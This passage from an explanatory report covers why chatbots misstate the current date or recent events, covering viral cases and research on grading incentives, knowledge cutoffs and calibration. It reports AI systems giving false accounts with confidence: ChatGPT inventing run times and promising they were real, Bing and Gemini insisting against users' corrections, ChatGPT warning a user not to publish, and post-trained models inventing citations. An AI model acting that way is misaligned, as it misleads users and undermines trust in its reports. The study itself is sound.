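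Earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT conceded that it should have said "I'm not aware of that event" and recommended checking, but in the same message it asserted that there was no credible evidence of an arrest.

The blog also reprints an essay by Abe Gurko, who argued with ChatGPT that April about who was mayor of New York. Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, but ChatGPT insisted that Eric Adams was still mayor before eventually giving in. When Gurko later showed it an essay about the dispute, it again claimed that Adams was mayor and warned him not to publish it. The argument had not changed the model's weights, so the old answer could return.

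### ChatGPT's invented running time

In a video that spread widely in spring 2026, the TikTok creator Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run. A few seconds later, Husk told it to stop, and it announced a time of more than ten minutes. When Husk objected, it replied, "I promise I'm giving you the real time". Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* that Husk then told it that it could admit it couldn't do this, but it stood by its answer.

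The host of the podcast *Mostly Human* showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman called it a "known issue", explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and estimated that a fix might take another year. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* reports that Husk then played Altman's explanation to ChatGPT. It answered, "I definitely have a time capability", and gave a time of 7 minutes 42 seconds for another run that had again ended almost at once.

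These are false assertions, because the model had no way to determine how long the run took. Web search would not have helped, since no website records when Husk started running. Both figures are ordinary times for a mile, so the model probably produced the kind of number that usually follows a request to time one. It could not give the right figure without a timer, but it could have answered, "I can't time you."

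### Results of games that had not started

Most of the errors so far came from treating the present as the past. Chatbots also report future events as if they had happened, and Bing did so in the same week as the *Avatar* exchange. On 8 February 2023, the Associated Press asked it for the most important sports news of the past 24 hours, expecting to hear about LeBron James's basketball scoring record. *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron’s big day* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Bing instead described the Super Bowl, which was still four days away. Bing said the Philadelphia Eagles had beaten the Kansas City Chiefs 31–28, gave the lengths of throws and field goals, and named three songs from the half-time show. The Chiefs won the real game 38–35.

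Assuming too early a date could explain why Bing denied that a film was out, but it makes a premature Super Bowl report harder to explain. Chatbots can also make this kind of error when they have the correct date. NESN (2024), a sports broadcaster, quotes an answer ChatGPT gave a user on the day of the next year's Super Bowl. It correctly gave the date as 11 February 2024, but said the game had "already happened" the day before and the San Francisco 49ers had won 34–28. The Chiefs won the game, as they had the year before.

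The clearest case is a post that Google's app showed on Saturday 20 December 2025, hours before the Eagles played the Washington Commanders. It announced that the Eagles had won 27–17 and secured their division title. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game* (2025) reports that the post included invented highlights and linked to a local television station's preview. The preview was accurate and said only that the Eagles could win the title.

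If the model wrote the post from the preview, it had a current source but reported a possible result as an actual one. The post included a warning that AI can make mistakes, and the Inquirer includes no other response from Google.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Likely cause | Cases | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model had no access to the information | Gemini 3 with Karpathy; Gemini 2.5 in AI Studio; ChatGPT's running times | Gemini 3 accepted the year once search was on; Altman said that the voice model had no timer |
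| The product could search but probably did not | ChatGPT and Perplexity on Maduro | ChatGPT searched and answered correctly two days later |
| The model had the date but treated it as hypothetical | Gemini 3 with Blair's newsletter | The trace repeats the correct date |
| The model had the year but reasoned badly from it | AI Overviews on "next year" | The answer gives the year as 2026 |
| The model turned a forecast into a result | Google's app on the Eagles; possibly Bing on the Super Bowl | The app's post links to an accurate preview |

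The AI Overviews of May 2025 could belong in more than one row, because an old web page, old training data or a failure to use the current date could each have produced them. Karpathy's case could also belong in a different row if his system prompt contained an old date. A knowledge cutoff partly explains the cases in the first three rows, except for ChatGPT's running times, which had nothing to do with the age of its training data. It does not fully explain any of them, because a model without current information can still say that it lacks it. The wording of the replies is little help in identifying the cause, since ChatGPT was about as firm when it had no timer as when it had not searched.

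### Why viral failures give no error rate

Like the Bing transcript, most of these exchanges became known because someone chose to post them, and audiences reward the funniest failures. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) reports that Husk's videos have received more than 15 million likes on TikTok. On Instagram, the likes, comments and shares on Husk's posts consistently total more than 10% of the account's follower count, compared with less than 1% for a typical post from an account of that size. The video in which ChatGPT responds to Altman reached about 225%. Axios concludes that videos of AI failing spread far faster than videos of it working, but its numbers support this only indirectly because they compare Husk with other accounts, not failures with successes.

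Performance also varies by product, so a video of one chatbot failing shows little about a stronger one. Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people assumed, which gave its cutoff as April 2024. In a post Willison quotes, Karpathy contrasted the free voice mode, which fails simple questions in Instagram videos, with OpenAI's best paid coding model, which can work for an hour on a large program.

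Testers also choose questions they expect chatbots to get wrong. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* describes how Husk asked OpenAI's newly released voice model, GPT-Live-1, how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". It said two, but the answer is four. A tester can try many questions and post only the one that works as a joke. Small changes in wording can also change the result, as when Google failed on "Is it 2025?" but not on "What year is it?"

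Barrett's test is less open to this objection because the published results include the chatbots that answered correctly. But it covered one extraordinary event on one morning. Two of the four products that Marcus mentions gave false denials. Even if those were four independent answers drawn at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

The real error rate is not necessarily lower than the viral cases suggest, because errors that nobody notices don't get posted. The famous examples concern the current year, a captured president and the Super Bowl, subjects on which almost any reader can spot a mistake. Subodha Kumar, a professor of statistics at Temple University, told the Inquirer that an AI error is sometimes "so wrong that you can detect it" and sometimes not. Someone who asks a chatbot to name the head of a small foreign ministry,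 and gets last year's minister, will probably believe the answer and not report it.

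## Theory: why a model guesses the date and states the guess as fact

A model that has learned its training text well can still give an outdated answer, such as the name of last year's minister. The text stops at the cutoff and covers some periods much better than others. These limits help explain why a model would guess an old year, but not why it states the guess as fact or repeats it when a user objects. The explanations for those behaviors rest partly on theorems, partly on simplified models and partly on conjecture.

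### Thin coverage of the last months

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 web pages discuss a month's events during that month, and that 100 new pages discuss them in every later month. Training data that end in January 2025 would contain 7,000 pages about January 2020, 3,400 about January 2023 and only 1,000 about January 2025. The latest month has the fewest pages, although people wrote just as much about it at the time.

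Counts from real training data are consistent with this. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year occurs in phrases like "In 2008" in the text used to train OLMo 2. The data ran to December 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the main body of text and 2010 in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of pre-training.

Such a large gap probably has causes besides the delay in writing. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that new web crawls contain much old text, and that software for removing duplicates misses copies with small changes. They measured how well several models predicted successive monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the model predicted versions from 2019 best. A model can therefore reproduce an outdated version of a fact even when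 its training data include the current one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also gave OLMo 2's base models 54 unfinished sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". The models completed 4% of them with the answer that was current at the cutoff and 81% with an older one. The older answers had once been correct, and writers in 2012 and 2016 had also used the words "most recent". The other 15% of completions had never been correct. The models' choice of verb tenses fits a year much closer to the cutoff, so this test doesn't capture everything they have learned about time.

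In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Part of the first drop came from refusals, which rose from 29% to 47%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model had one large round of training on text up to early 2023 and a more selective update afterwards.

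Not every model shows this pattern. Grok 4 scored about 1.7 on events from the start of 2021 until late 2024. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), an older study of news forecasting, reports that every model it tested declined faster after September 2021. Its explanation, thinner coverage of later periods, is only a hypothesis.

A film due soon after the training cutoff is an extreme case of thin coverage. If the training data end in January 2025 and the film opens in March, every page about it describes it as upcoming. Even a film that opened two weeks before the cutoff may have a year of previews and only two weeks of reviews. A model trained on these pages will give a high probability to "is not out yet", which may be what happened with Bing and *Avatar*. The pages were accurate when written. To determine that they are out of date, the model has to compare the release date with at least an estimate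 of today's date.

### How sampling hides the doubt

When a model spreads its probability over several years, sampling picks one of them. A model that gives 2024 a probability of 50% will therefore write "The year is 2024" about half the time, as flatly as OLMo 2 named 2023.

To express doubt, the model would have to write a word like "probably" before the year. How often it does so depends on the probability it assigns to such a word at that point in the sentence. Post-training can change that probability without changing the probabilities the model assigns to different years, so a model can give two years equal probability and still hardly ever write "probably".

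Kalai and colleagues argue that a model's wrong answers come from fitting it to text, and that its failure to express doubt comes from how developers grade the results. Writing one word at a time isn't necessarily the cause of the errors, since, as they point out, people also produce one word at a time.

### The best guess without a clock

A model without a date in its prompt can still make a reasonable estimate. Suppose its training data end in January 2025, the developer releases it in September 2025, and people use it at a steady rate until the end of August 2026. Four of those twelve months fall in 2025 and eight in 2026, so when someone asks for the year, the correct answer is 2026 with probability 2/3 and 2025 with probability 1/3. It is never 2024, even though 2024 is the last year the training data cover in full.

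Suppose there is a 2/3 chance that the year is 2026 and a 1/3 chance that it is 2025. A model that always answered "2026" would be right 67% of the time. If the software instead sampled the model's answer from the correct probabilities, it would be right only 56% of the time, because (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. Stating the year as fact would be overconfident in either case. A calibrated answer would be "It's probably 2026, but it could still be 2025."

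The estimate depends on the model's release and retirement dates, which the pre-training text can't contain because they come after it was written. The table shows how the probabilities change with those dates, assuming the model is used evenly between them.

| Release | End of use | Probability of 2025 | Probability of 2026 | Probability of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2026 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
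| September 2025 | August 2027 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| May 2025 | April 2026 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The bottom row assumes one year of use and uses the release date of Claude Sonnet 4, which came out four months after its stated cutoff. In that row, the better guess is 2025. Paleka and colleagues observe that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so an estimate based on older models would tend to be slightly too late. A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by teaching the model its expected release date in post-training.

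Under all of these assumptions, the year cannot be 2024. A model can be sure that today is no earlier than the latest text in its training data, so it has good reason to contradict a user who says the year is 2023, but no comparable reason to reject a later year. Bing and Gemini 3 wrongly insisted that the date could not be as late as their users claimed.

### What a user's correction should do

Now suppose that a user tells the model, "It is 2026." The user could be joking or mistaken, so the remark is not proof, but it might be 50 times likelier if the year really is 2026 than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

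new odds = old odds × 50

A probability of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1. The remark raises the odds to 100 to 1, a probability of 99%, so the model should accept the correction.

If the model instead mistakenly starts with a probability of 1% for 2026, its odds are 1 to 99. The same remark raises them to 50 to 99, or 34%, which leaves a 66% probability that the user is wrong. The model has weighed the evidence as the rule requires, so its disagreement comes entirely from the bad starting estimate. With any starting probability below about 2%, the model would still conclude that the user is probably wrong.

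Pages written before February 2025 mention 2026 mainly in plans, forecasts and fiction. A model trained on those pages could therefore assign a very low probability to the current year being 2026, if it treated them as a sample of the present. This explanation is conjecture, as is the idea that a chatbot's replies follow Bayes' rule.

A little independent evidence would also correct a bad starting estimate. A second item as strong as the user's remark would raise the odds from 50 to 99 to 2,500 to 99, or 96%. Karpathy showed articles, images and encyclopedia entries to Gemini 3, and it still refused to accept the year. The calculation can explain that refusal only if we also assume that the items were not independent. A person who forges one article can forge ten, so ten articles from the same person may count for little more than one.

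Results from the model's own search tool don't have this weakness, and Gemini 3 conceded once Karpathy turned search on. The Bayesian account fits that sequence, but so does another explanation, that a model may stick to an error because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues.

### Why pre-training leads to wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues offer the most developed theory of why models guess, first published in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the theory for *Nature* and adds an experiment. Both papers use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model generates. The theory has one part about pre-training and another about grading.

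The part about pre-training compares writing an answer with judging one. Imagine a collection of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rates in the two tasks are linked:

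errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration. If δ is close to zero and the judge misjudges 10% of statements, the model gives a wrong answer at least 19% of the time.

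The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out one stranger's birthday from another's. For such facts, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a narrower version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out the user's question and the option of saying "I don't know".

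The reasoning behind the 20% figure comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new ones. Similarly, if a large share of the facts in the training data occur only once, the data have probably missed many others.

This problem should be worse for events near the cutoff, because more of them will be mentioned only once in the training data. Neither paper tests that prediction.

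The theorem explains invented details better than outdated ones, such as a wrong year. It assumes that all the training text is valid, but "It is 2023" was true when someone wrote it and is false now. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on Kalai and Vempala's framework, points out that the framework counts as a "fact" any statement that the source documents may contain, with no separate test of truth. Under that definition, a model that copies "the film is not out yet" from an old article has made no error. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error, including questions that differ from the training data. A question asked in 2026 of a model with data from 2025 seems to be an example.

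### Calibration before and after post-training

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small in a base model. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its next-token predictions, so pre-training tends to remove the mismatch. This is a weak form of calibration because it applies at only one threshold, whereas a weather forecaster's calibration should hold at every level of confidence.

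The formula implies that a base model that never gave wrong answers about patternless facts would have a large δ, and so be badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Its outputs would be a poor match for ordinary text, but users could still trust the confidence it stated, so poor calibration in this technical sense doesn't rule out trustworthy answers.

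The evidence about what happens after post-training is much thinner. Kalai and colleagues reason that reinforcement learning no longer trains the model only to predict text, so nothing keeps δ small. The model could therefore lose calibration, but this reasoning doesn't prove that it must. The GPT-4 measurements that show such a loss cover only multiple-choice questions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

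Developers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading "I don't know" is never the best answer, however unsure the model is, because a guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still give it a lower mark than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

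Two OpenAI models show the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

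Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include a penalty for errors and state it in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, with t = 0.75 it is 3, and with t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.)

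The next table applies the 0.75 threshold to the model that has to guess the year. In each row, the model answers "It is 2026". Answering "I don't know" would score 0.

| Situation | Probability of 2026 | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, good estimate | 67% | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Good estimate, then the user's remark | 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
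| Starting estimate of 1%, then the user's remark | 34% | 0.34 | −1.66 |

Right-or-wrong grading favours a definite answer in every row. With the penalty, the model should name 2026 only after the user has mentioned it. In the bottom row, it should not insist that the user is wrong, because a denial would have a 66% chance of being right but score −0.34 on average. The penalty would therefore keep the model from arguing even though its initial estimate was bad.

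A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence is roughly right, so it would not have prevented the first error. Before the user's remark, the model with the 1% estimate gives a 99% probability that the year is not 2026, well above the threshold.

The model also has better options than "I don't know". In the example, "It is 2025 or 2026" is certain to be true. Kalai and colleagues say a model should give the most useful answer that meets the required confidence, which here means naming both years. They acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out such partial answers.

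Others have since taken up the argument. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the product is at least 80% confident. The testers do not tell the products about the penalty, because they want to measure how readily each one declines to answer in normal use. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the same incentive can be built directly into training. In one common form of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, a model receives a reward only for the right number and never for declining to answer.

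### A test of the incentives

In a talk on the 2025 work by Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version includes an experiment that examines whether the choice of scoring could discourage developers from fixing the problem. The experiment used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no final answer if they did not.

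This simple check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring deducted one point for each error, the check improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question.

In another version, the researchers told the models how they would score the answers. The models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

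The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look bad. It did not vary how developers trained the models, so it can't show that accuracy scores caused the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues also note that real users rarely say how serious an error would be.

### Which links are proved

| Link in the explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| Knowledge thins out well before the cutoff | Measured in some models, not found in Grok 4 |
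| Base models give wrong answers about facts that occur once in training | Proved for a simplified setting |
| Guessing beats "I don't know" under right-or-wrong grading | Proved |
| Answering pays only above confidence t under the penalty | Proved |
| The year is 2026 with probability 2/3, or 99% after the remark | Modelled, with invented inputs |
| Stubborn chatbots begin with too low a probability for the true year | Conjecture |
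| Right-or-wrong grading makes chatbots too firm about dates | Conjecture |

Critics of Kalai and colleagues mostly accept the proofs but dispute how much of chatbots' behaviour the incentives explain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model cannot detect the limits of its knowledge. On this view, "I don't know" is only a phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, so rewarding the phrase will not stop errors in unfamiliar ones.

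The SimpleQA results count against the strong form of this claim. Comparing two answers from the same model removed many errors, so the model's outputs contain some information about when it is likely to be wrong.

For dates, a learned habit may be enough. A model can follow the rule "if a question concerns a time after your cutoff, say you can't be sure" without detecting that it lacks the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 95% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about events after December 2024, which is consistent with such a rule. The objection is stronger when a question contains no date. When someone asks where a film is showing, the model has no obvious sign that the answer depends on recent events.

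*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that calibration and abstention help, but attributes the underlying failure to the model's incomplete picture of the world. A chatbot that declines to name the year avoids an error but still leaves the user without an answer. The paper adds that retrieval does not fully solve the problem either, since a model may misread what it finds or fail to resolve a conflict between a retrieved fact and its training. Kalai and colleagues agree that search has limits, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive.

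The most direct test of the incentive theory so far concerns invented citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered predictions before putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations in the prompt raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models. A simple scoring program based only on the surface features of citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

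The results so far fit the theory except on one prediction. If models invent citations because they are rewarded for it, the increase should be largest on the questions where the incentive to do so is strongest, but it was not. The test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. A repeat with fifteen versions had an 83% chance and also found no such effect. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may just be following instructions, supplying a citation when someone asks for one, as a chatbot supplies a year when someone asks what year it is.

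Naboulsi concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training. For dates, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in how they are graded. One would get right-or-wrong scores, and the other would face a stated penalty for errors. The developer would then ask both for the year without giving them a clock. If the theory is right, the second copy should name a single year less often and be right more often when it does.

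## Experiments on which year models assume and whether they know where their knowledge ends

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a similar experiment on another ingredient of post-training, the example conversations. They took the smaller base version of OLMo 2, which has about one billion weights, and trained several copies of it on altered versions of the same conversations. For eight copies, they shifted every four-digit number in the conversations by an amount fixed for each copy, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. They then asked each copy for the current year. Seven answers matched the year implied by the shift, and the eighth was one year off. The answer from the copy with the largest shift was 2223.

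Another copy was trained only on the 76% of conversations that contained no number of 1000 or more. Whenever this copy named a year, it named 2021, while a control copy trained on all the conversations named 2023. The base model's answers had varied far more, with a standard deviation of 15 years between phrasings. Training the model to answer questions was therefore enough to make it settle on one year, and the years in the examples influenced which one. The copy trained without those examples gave its year a probability of only 19%, compared with 47.5% for the control copy, but named it just as consistently.

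### The year implied by verb tense

A model's choice of verb tense also implies a year. A writer today would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models this fragment with each year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probabilities of the past forms "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. They grouped the present with the future because the present tense can also describe future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

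They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 20 billion weights. On average, the tense-based year was 0.85 years, or about ten months, from the end of the model's training data. The result did not depend on the exact fragment, since sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2023", produced a similar switch near the cutoff.

This estimate is much better than the one an earlier method gave for the same models. Cheng and colleagues had looked for the monthly version of Wikipedia that each model predicted best, but the date of that version missed the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years. For the smaller OLMo 2, whose training data ran to December 2023, the best-predicted version was from October 2018, whereas the model's verbs switched tense at 2023.

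Old copies of web pages probably affect the two methods differently. A 2018 article still on the web makes a model better at predicting the 2018 version, which is a sign of an early cutoff under the Wikipedia method. The same article gives the model little evidence about whether 2022 is in the past or the future, because its writer had little reason to mention 2022.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted verb tenses in OLMo 2's training text. In text from the last stage of pre-training, the verbs used with the exact phrase "In [year] there" switched from past to present or future at 2024. A looser count, of years and verbs in the same sentence, put the switch at 2023. The two OLMo 2 models switched at 2024 and 2023. A model can therefore acquire a fairly accurate tense-based year by reproducing patterns in its training text, without a separate record of today's date.

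A version of the test that named months was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.75 years. More than half of the total error came from the larger OLMo 2, which switched tense at January 2029, five years too late. The other twelve models missed by less than five months on average.

The test also stopped working when the prompt implied the year by naming an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. OLMo 2 still favoured the past tense, and more strongly after post-training. The phrasing may be responsible, since people mostly write "During the …, there" about things that have already happened. Still, users who ask about a film usually give its title and not its year, so the models' accuracy with explicit years may not carry over to such questions.

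### What happens when the prompt states the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues found evidence against a single internal estimate of the date controlling both a model's verb tense and its answer to "What year is it?" If there were one, correcting it would correct both. In the larger OLMo 2 model, they copied part of the internal numbers computed for one year into the model's processing of another. The verb changed tense accordingly, which showed that the copied numbers controlled the tense. When they switched off parts of the network to find what similarly controlled the stated year, the parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

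The researchers then tried to use a system prompt to change both the year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply. They had trained one copy of the smaller OLMo 2 on conversations that began with the sentence "The current year is 2023". In the test, they replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year in the prompt in 94.6% of trials, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. A copy without that training stated the right year in 50.7% of trials and was off by nearly seven years on average. Models therefore use a date line much more reliably after seeing such lines in post-training.

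The 1.7% figure understates how useful prompting would be in an ordinary product. The test covered 351 years, most of them decades from the present, and six matched. Whatever the prompt said, the year implied by the model's verb tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must have come from those twelve years, and prompting worked half the time within that range. A product usually needs to move the date forward by only a year or two, but a method that fails half the time would still leave many errors.

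Larger models did better on average, though not consistently. The table shows how often some of the other models gave an exact match when the system prompt included a date.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Stated year matched | Tense-based year matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 100% | 53.3% |

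The largest Qwen model had the best tense-based result of any model. But the largest Gemma model often failed even to state the year it had been given, a task a smaller Gemma model did almost perfectly. The experiment included none of the leading commercial models, so it can't show whether the gap persists in them.

Editing the weights directly did not make the stated year and the tense-based year agree either. One edit changed the stated year to every target the researchers tried, but the tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Another edit moved the tense-based year to within six years of each target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

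These results suggest how a chatbot could have the right date and still describe last year's events as upcoming. Bing in the *Avatar* exchange and Gemini 3 with Blair's newsletter both stated the correct date but failed to apply it, much like the models in the experiment.

The resemblance doesn't establish a cause. The tense test measures which verb a model puts after a short fragment, whereas a conversation contains other clues and a reply contains many words. The researchers also didn't ask the models whether anything had happened. A closer test would put today's date in the prompt, ask about an event scheduled between the cutoff and today, and record whether the model described it as past, as future or as something it could not confirm.

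### The cutoffs that models report

A model that has today's date also needs a roughly correct estimate of when its training data end. Without one, it can't identify which questions concern the period in between. The simplest test is to ask the model for its cutoff and compare the answer with a measured one.

Cheng and colleagues developed one of the first ways to measure a model's knowledge cutoff and found that the cutoff can depend on the kind of text. Several older models' knowledge of New York Times articles ended in early 2020, when their training data ended. Some newer models' knowledge of Wikipedia matched versions from years before their stated cutoffs. They give the example of someone who asks a model for tax advice when its stated cutoff is 2023 but its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

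Their method requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues instead used questions about the news, and they also asked each model for its cutoff. Grok 4's scores began to fall in November 2024, the month that its developer, xAI, gives as the cutoff. When asked, Grok 4 gave October or November 2023, about a year too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its scores began to fall in September 2023 and nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI states, in mid-2024.

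September 2021 is also the cutoff that OpenAI states for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Many web pages discuss that date or contain text that ChatGPT generated, so gpt-oss-120b may have learned the older model's cutoff as its own. This is a guess, but a model has to learn its cutoff from text, and text about other models is much more common than text about a model that does not yet exist.

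Pęzik and colleagues measured a knowledge boundary, the date at which a model's scores fall, for 34 models. Where a model had more than one, the counts here use the last. Twenty models gave a cutoff more than a month before their boundary, eight gave one more than a month after it, and five were within a month. The remaining model gave only the year 2023. The eight with late cutoffs included Kimi K2, which gave April 2025 although its boundary was in January, and several of Meta's Llama models.

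The models' answers to the news questions sometimes reflected where their knowledge ended more accurately than the cutoff dates they named. Grok 4 declined only 6.5% of questions about events that took place before the point where its scores fell. Some of these events were from 2024, and it should not have known about them if its reported cutoff was right. It declined 77% of questions about events after the later of its two boundaries. The cutoff Grok 4 gave when asked was therefore a misleading guide to when it would stop answering.

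Other models still answered most questions after the last measured boundary. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 declined 13%, compared with 99% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users may see fewer refusals than this, because the test instructions were not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

Many of the questions also gave the date of the event, a clue that it might be too recent for the model to know about. Pęzik and colleagues describe a question without that clue. They asked Llama 3.1 about factory workers whose blood lead level was at the limit the European Union had set in February 2024. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not mention that its information might be out of date.

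The benchmark also leaves out events like the one that Bing got wrong. Pęzik and colleagues rejected questions whose answers a model could have predicted, which ruled out most scheduled events. One rejected question was about the date of the London world premiere of *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Excluding these questions makes the cutoff easier to measure, but the results are of little use for estimating how often a model denies that a planned event has taken place.

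A model that is wrong about its knowledge cutoff can mistake a past date for a future one. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a post in which Willison asked Google's Nano Banana model for important events of December 2024. The model replied that the date was in the future, although Google's documentation gave its cutoff as June 2025.

In a similar case, Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly said that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco.

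If GPT-4o learned about the meeting in training, its belief about its cutoff had kept it from using that knowledge. But Paleka and colleagues caution that it may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. In that case, the prompt replaced a false denial with a guess that happened to be right. A researcher can't tell which happened from a single question, and would need to test many facts from each period and estimate how often guessing succeeds.

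### Claims to know particular facts

Research on whether models can judge their own answers began before the Bing exchange. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities large models assigned to their answers matched well with how often those answers were right. They also trained models to predict which questions they could answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report found in 2023 that calibration got worse after post-training. Neither study examined the date at which a model's knowledge ends.

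Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with a benchmark called FinDendro. They were interested in backtesting, which means checking whether a model could have predicted past prices or economic figures. A backtest is fair only if the model does not already know the outcome, so analysts need to find out what it knows. Some rely on the developer's stated cutoff, some ask the model, and some instruct it to answer as if it were an earlier date.

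FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For each fact, the researchers first asked the model to choose the right value from a short list, usually of four. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with a statement that the model did not know and was guessing, so the model's choice showed both its answer and whether it claimed to know it.

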